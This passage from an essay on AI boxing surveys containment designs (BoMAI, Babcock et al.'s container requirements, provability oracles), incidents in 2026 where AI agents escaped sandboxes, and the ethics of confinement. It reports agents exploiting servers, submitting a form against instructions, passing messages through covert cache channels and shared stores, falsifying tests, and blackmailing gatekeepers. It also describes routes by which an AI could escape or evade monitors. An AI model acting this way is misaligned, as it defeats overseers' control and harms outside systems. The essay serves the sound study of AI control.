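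Both results describe the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough to make plans about the outside. Their evidence for the memory assumption is slight. They found that among better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. Nobody could run BoMAI as they define it, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

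BoMAI also exposes the operator to a risk that neither oracle design allows, because it earns reward for convincing answers, which need not be correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since operators who discover a mistake can start another episode and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. That is reassuring if they discover the mistake before they act on it. If BoMAI proposed a faulty design for a chemical plant, it would have no incentive to cause or prevent an explosion.

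They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. The operator would then also lose any useful answer from that episode.

### What a container has to do

All three designs assume that the machinery works. The room has to be sealed, the oracle has to shut down on time, and the checker has to report the true outcome. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked what software and hardware would need to do to meet such requirements during tests of AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks.

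One example is an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. An AI could use one to set the score to the largest number the game can store, then discover that the software around the game accepts even larger numbers, and break into that as well. Each escape would raise its score enormously, so an AI whose only goal was a high score would end up running code on a server.

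Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container:

- **Block unintended channels.** These include internet access, radio interference, deleted files left on a disk, and anything the AI could store in one test and read in the next.
- **Protect the records.** Log files and debugging tools must show what the AI actually computed, and the AI must have no control over them.
- **Make checks reliable.** The AI must be unable to remove its tripwires or study them in detail.
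- **Make tests repeatable.** The same inputs must produce the same behaviour, so that researchers can rerun a suspicious test with more instruments attached.
- **Allow a secure reset.** Researchers must be able to return the hardware to a clean state, which means the AI must never be able to rewrite its firmware, the permanent software inside hardware components.
- **Isolate tests from one another.** AIs in separate experiments must have no way to communicate.

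An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for most of the others. An AI on a disconnected machine could still falsify its own test results, which might lead its builders to release it themselves. OpenAI's agents broke the last requirement in 2026 by leaving instructions for one another in a shared store of software.

No available tool met all six requirements, and every tool had known weaknesses. Security researchers were still finding bugs in virtual machines, which run one operating system inside another to keep a program away from the real hardware. Careful programming also couldn't rule out attacks on the hardware, such as RowHammer, in which a program reads the same parts of memory so often that neighbouring bits change. Researchers had done this with code running in a web browser. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted several layers of defence, arranged so that the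 AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking the one inside it. Alarms in the outer layers would give developers a chance to shut the AI down before it escaped.

Multiplying the layers' chances of failure overstates how much extra layers help, because an AI skilled enough to find a flaw in one layer is more likely to find flaws in the others. The AI's outputs also pass through every layer to the developers, and Babcock and colleagues singled out this route as especially important to defend. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) argued in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* that teams who build protective mechanisms separately may leave gaps between them. They based this on experience with other software and did not test a container.

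Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much it burdens developers. Light measures, such as an off switch within easy reach, take about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium measures noticeably slow the AI or its development. Heavy measures, such as Yampolskiy's multiple-choice answers, severely limit the AI's usefulness. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but would probably fail against an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

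A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, turned these requirements into a programme of work. They told developers to begin with a threat model, an account of what the AI might want and what it might be able to do. They also paid more attention to staff. An alarm that reports exactly what the AI did could deliver a message from the AI to whoever reads the report, so the containment system might have to censor its alerts. Security that is awkward to use is also a risk, because a frustrated researcher may disable an essential part of it to get their work done.

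In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that somebody had discovered a critical flaw within the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual machine they looked at. They saw no reason to believe that any of these products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than a human's. They regarded containment as a way to test AIs while researchers worked on better goals for them, and agreed with its critics that it was no long-term solution.

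### Government guidance in 2026

Governments took up the subject after the escapes of 2026. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, drew attention to the break-in at Hugging Face. In November it published *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI systems. The agency advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. They should also give the agent few permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The agency warns them not to rely only on written instructions to the AI or on its built-in safeguards.

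Much of this matches what Babcock and colleagues had recommended, including the threat model and the ability to stop a test. British agencies reached similar conclusions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August to block network connections by default and allow only those a task needs. It acknowledged that agents might find flaws in the controls around them. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the changes it made after its own agents used internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

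The main difference between the Australian advice and the oracle designs is that the advice lets an AI run code, use tools, hold credentials and connect to networks, because testers can't measure hacking ability with multiple-choice answers. Giving such an agent fewer permissions reduces the number of systems it can reach, but it doesn't make the remaining connections safe, as the escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes had shown.

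## Whether a boxed AI is useful, whether it will stay boxed, and whether boxing is right

Other uses of an AI besides testing also conflict with a tight box, and premise 3 has to hold for them too. The builders want something from the AI, and whatever they take out of the box will have effects outside it.

### The usefulness dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a dilemma between containing an AI and using it. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They agree that people could make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but then nobody could use it to cure cancer. If the builders let the AI's inventions out, those inventions give it a way to influence the world.

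Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who builds what it designs. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act on the physical world through her.

Training Alice to resist persuasion would not help. She might win every round of the AI-box experiment and still build a machine with a second function she can't see, because building the machine is her job.

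The first half of the dilemma is plainly right. The second half, that people lose the safety of the box once they use the AI for anything, is a stronger claim. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by comparing a superintelligence's invention to a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick whoever inspects it. That comparison doesn't fit every useful output, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a little while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 589, but anyone given 19 and 31 can multiply them and confirm the answer without trusting whoever supplied it.

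### A proof that a program can check

Yudkowsky described an AI limited to answers of this kind on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He called it a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. It works roughly as follows:

1. People write a mathematical statement in a formal language.
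2. The AI searches for a formal proof, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.
3. A simple, trusted program checks every line and reports only whether the proof is valid. Nobody reads the proof itself.

If the checker works and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the AI is hostile. Keeping the proof from human readers also stops the AI from passing them hidden messages, the risk that made Yampolskiy distrust free text. The AI still has a little influence, because it can withhold a proof it has found. A failure might mean that no proof exists, that the problem was too hard or that the AI chose not to answer, so people should act only on accepted proofs.

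The machinery remains a weak point, because an AI that could corrupt the checker through a hardware flaw such as RowHammer would not need a valid proof. The design strengthens premise 2 much more than premise 1.

Such an oracle could be useful outside pure mathematics. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. An AI that found such proofs quickly could help secure a great deal of software, including the software that AI boxes run on. People would still have to write the specifications, and a valid proof based on a careless specification can lead them to trust software that isn't secure.

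Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do enough with the oracle. He knew of no theorem whose proof would protect the world from the next superintelligence, which might not be in a box.

### Drugs and machines

Companies test new drugs on volunteers because nobody can prove from axioms that a drug is safe for people. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than one person in 1,000 under the conditions of the trial.

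That calculation does not cover conditions the trial left out, and a hostile designer could exploit them. A drug might cause harm only after ten years, or only in people who also take a second drug that the AI plans to recommend later. Engineers would have similar trouble with a machine that relied on unfamiliar physics, because they would not know which tests to run.

Builders can reduce this risk by asking for less. Chemists might accept only compounds that resemble drugs they already understand, and engineers might reject any part whose purpose they can't explain. They would lose only some of the AI's best ideas. Usefulness and safety therefore trade off gradually, and Yudkowsky and Soares overstate their case when they treat any useful output as unsafe. But they are right about the inventions people most want from a superintelligence, which no human could have produced or can fully check.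 Premise 3 is therefore true for modest uses but doubtful for the ambitious ones that would justify building such a system.

### One careful developer

Premise 4 requires everyone able to build a dangerous AI to accept those losses. In "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk" (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed actions society might take, external constraints developers might place on an AI, such as confinement, and ways they might design it to be safe from within. They saw some value in confinement, but one developer's decision to confine its AI does not bind the others. A laboratory that does so gives up part of what the system could earn, and a competitor that allows its AI more freedom gains an advantage. Requiring a person to approve every decision also slows the system down, so companies and armies have a reason to drop that requirement once their rivals have.

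Even small chances of failure add up across developers. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of keeping their AI confined for a decade, and those chances were independent, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60%. In practice, the chances aren't independent. An accident at one laboratory may lead the others to take more care, but a flaw in software they all use could let all their AIs escape at once.

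In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts that air gaps might be one safeguard among several, but he lists problems they leave unsolved. Operators still have to talk to the AI, and people can be influenced. Companies profit by deploying their systems widely, and hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT. The system's code and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) also must not leak, because a thief who copied them could run the same AI without an air gap. Bengio adds that even bad actors would have to follow the same procedures, so he calls for strong public policies, including international ones.

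He also thought that success with one safe design would not be enough. He was confident that people could build useful superhuman oracles that were safe because they had no goals. But somebody could then write a short program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the next step towards a goal, carries out the step and reports the result. The combined system would pursue that goal even though the oracle had none. Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, used ChatGPT in this way.

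Bengio (2025), in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, called the commercial drive to release powerful agents "immense". He proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and justify predictions without acting as an agent. One use would be to check the actions that other companies' agents propose and block those above a set level of risk. This would give developers a way to limit the risk from agents already on the market. But the proposal is mainly an attempt to build an AI without deceptive aims, so it requires developers to succeed at shaping an AI's aims, which boxing was supposed to make unnecessary.

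### Training and testing after the escapes

AI companies became more willing to confine their systems in 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October Anthropic expanded restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations. Anthropic also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. OpenAI announced its own restrictions about two weeks after Anthropic did.

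Anthropic had found further cases of its Claude models misusing real websites. When a scientific tool on a university's server gave Claude Mythos Preview an error, the model found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the server. Another model submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. The company called these cases substantially less severe than the earlier break-ins. It also began removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools, which is the behaviour a box is meant to prevent.

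A developer's caution doesn't always extend to its contractors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of the earlier incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's testing environment.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had removed live internet access during training for all its frontier (most advanced) models. Its statement, reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" where models learn to browse, search and use applications on stored copies of web pages. On 20 September, a model got out of the first version through a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

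During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses. It had kept a few connections to services for collecting measurements, storing logs and confirming users' identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services and ways out of their virtual machines.

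Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the discovery of another way for agents to communicate, through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent changes what the cache contains, and another measures how long certain data takes to load. A fast load can stand for 1 and a slow load for 0. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

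OpenAI said that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That is encouraging, but difficult or conspicuous routes may still exist. The search also relied on today's models, and a more capable model might find routes they missed. OpenAI has set aside computing power to keep repeating the search.

### What an air gap would cost

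Removing a model's live internet access is a weaker measure than an air gap, which would disconnect the whole data centre. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the gain in security would justify this for a company acting alone.

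Adler described the burden in terms of where people would have to work and did not estimate its monetary cost. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whom InfoCom also cites, explained why the work is hard to isolate. Training draws on many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. With each change, someone could add a connection by mistake.

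Even the weaker measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", OpenAI wrote in August about securing its research environments. Adler's remark about a company acting alone helps explain why the weaker measures came first. If every company had to move its researchers to its data centres, none would lose ground to the others by doing so.

### Boxing after release

Stored web pages may work almost as well as live ones in training, because a model can practise filling in a form without sending it to anyone. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". But customers need agents with access to live services. OpenAI sells agents called Dots that browse the web and use apps on a customer's behalf, and an agent can't answer a customer's email without access to it. Other companies sell products that read people's messages,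 photographs and calendars.

A company can confine a model for months and then connect it to the world on the day of release. Training offline still protects outsiders during those months and lets the company find faults before customers do. It is less informative about how the model will behave after release. Stored pages never change, and submitting a form on one has no consequences, so a capable model might work out whether it is using stored pages or the live web and behave differently on the live web. A model that doesn't plan to behave differently might still have learned in training that careless clicks do no harm.

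Releasing an AI also makes it harder to shut down or contain later. Bengio pointed out that people who depend on an AI's services may resist an attempt to unplug it. A company that cut its agents off from the internet would disrupt every business that relied on them, whereas a laboratory can pause a training run with little effect on anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "They won't." They were too pessimistic about training, where two leading companies have accepted real drawbacks to restrict internet access. They also gave companies too much credit by believing that AIs were already kept off the internet during training. The evidence on what happens after release mostly supports them. Both companies also said their restrictions would last until their safeguards improve, and both acted only after their systems had done damage. If the first escape of a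 superintelligence were catastrophic, nobody could learn from it.

### Wrongs inside the box

Even a perfectly secure box would not prevent what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called "mind crime", meaning wrongs that take place within an AI's own computation. An AI that wanted to understand people might simulate them in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It might create trillions of them, expose them to various situations and destroy them once it had learned enough. None of this has to affect anything outside the box. Confinement might even give the AI more reason to run such simulations, because an AI with few chances to observe people has to predict them some other way.

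Simulated people could also become hostages. In Stuart Armstrong's 2010 post "The AI in a box boxes you", the AI threatens to create millions of conscious copies of its gatekeeper and torture them unless the gatekeeper releases it. It claims that it has already placed copies in this same situation, so the gatekeeper can't be sure of being the original. A firm policy of ignoring threats is a reasonable defence, since an AI that expects a threat to fail has little reason to make it. Limiting the AI's computing power also helps, because simulating millions of people in detail would presumably require a lot of it.

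A confined AI may have interests. In "Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?" (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans or other animals. Their examples include constraint, deception, surveillance and death. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong and that researchers should look for measures that serve both.

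Boxing can involve confinement, surveillance, deception and memory erasure. An oracle spends its whole existence confined while operators watch its behaviour. Bostrom's fake network port works only if the AI believes it is real, and a simulated world may deceive its inhabitant about almost everything. Resetting an AI after each question erases whatever it has just experienced, if it experiences anything.

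### Uncertainty and self-defence

One reply is that nobody knows whether an AI can suffer, while the danger to people is serious. But that danger is also uncertain, and an AI can exist in many copies. If there is a 1% chance that a system can suffer and a company runs a million copies, the expected number of sufferers is 10,000, though the actual number would probably be either a million or zero, since identical copies are likely to be alike in this respect. A low probability therefore isn't enough to dismiss the concern, but it does matter when protecting the AI would put people at risk.

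Some protections for AI systems are easy to provide. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which makes retirement more like a pause than a deletion. Even this adds some security risk, because someone could steal a stored copy.

Confinement may also matter less to an AI than to a person. A human prisoner loses contact with family, work and the outdoors, and an AI that never wanted such things might not miss them. The case for boxing is strongest for an AI that keeps trying to get out, but this argument is least convincing for that AI, because its attempts are some evidence that confinement frustrates it.

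Supporters of boxing can also appeal to self-defence, as Tegmark did at the museum debate. Self-defence normally requires a real threat and a necessary and proportionate response. Confining an AI that has attacked someone may meet that standard, but boxing usually starts before the AI has attacked anyone.

Quarantine is a closer comparison. Governments sometimes confine people who may carry a dangerous disease, even though they have done nothing wrong. Most people accept this if the risk is serious and no milder measure would work, and they expect the authorities to provide decent conditions and release people when the danger has passed. The same standards would allow developers to confine an AI during testing but require them to review the confinement, avoid needless deception and preserve the system where they safely can. They would not easily justify keeping a harmless AI boxed for ever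 to profit from its answers.

The comparison with quarantine leaves out that a developer chooses to create the AI, whereas a health authority doesn't create the people it quarantines. A developer who expected a system to be both sentient and too dangerous ever to release could avoid wronging it by not building it. Competitors' plans might give the developer a reason to build it anyway, but the AI would then be confined for its whole existence because of a race between companies that it had no part in starting.
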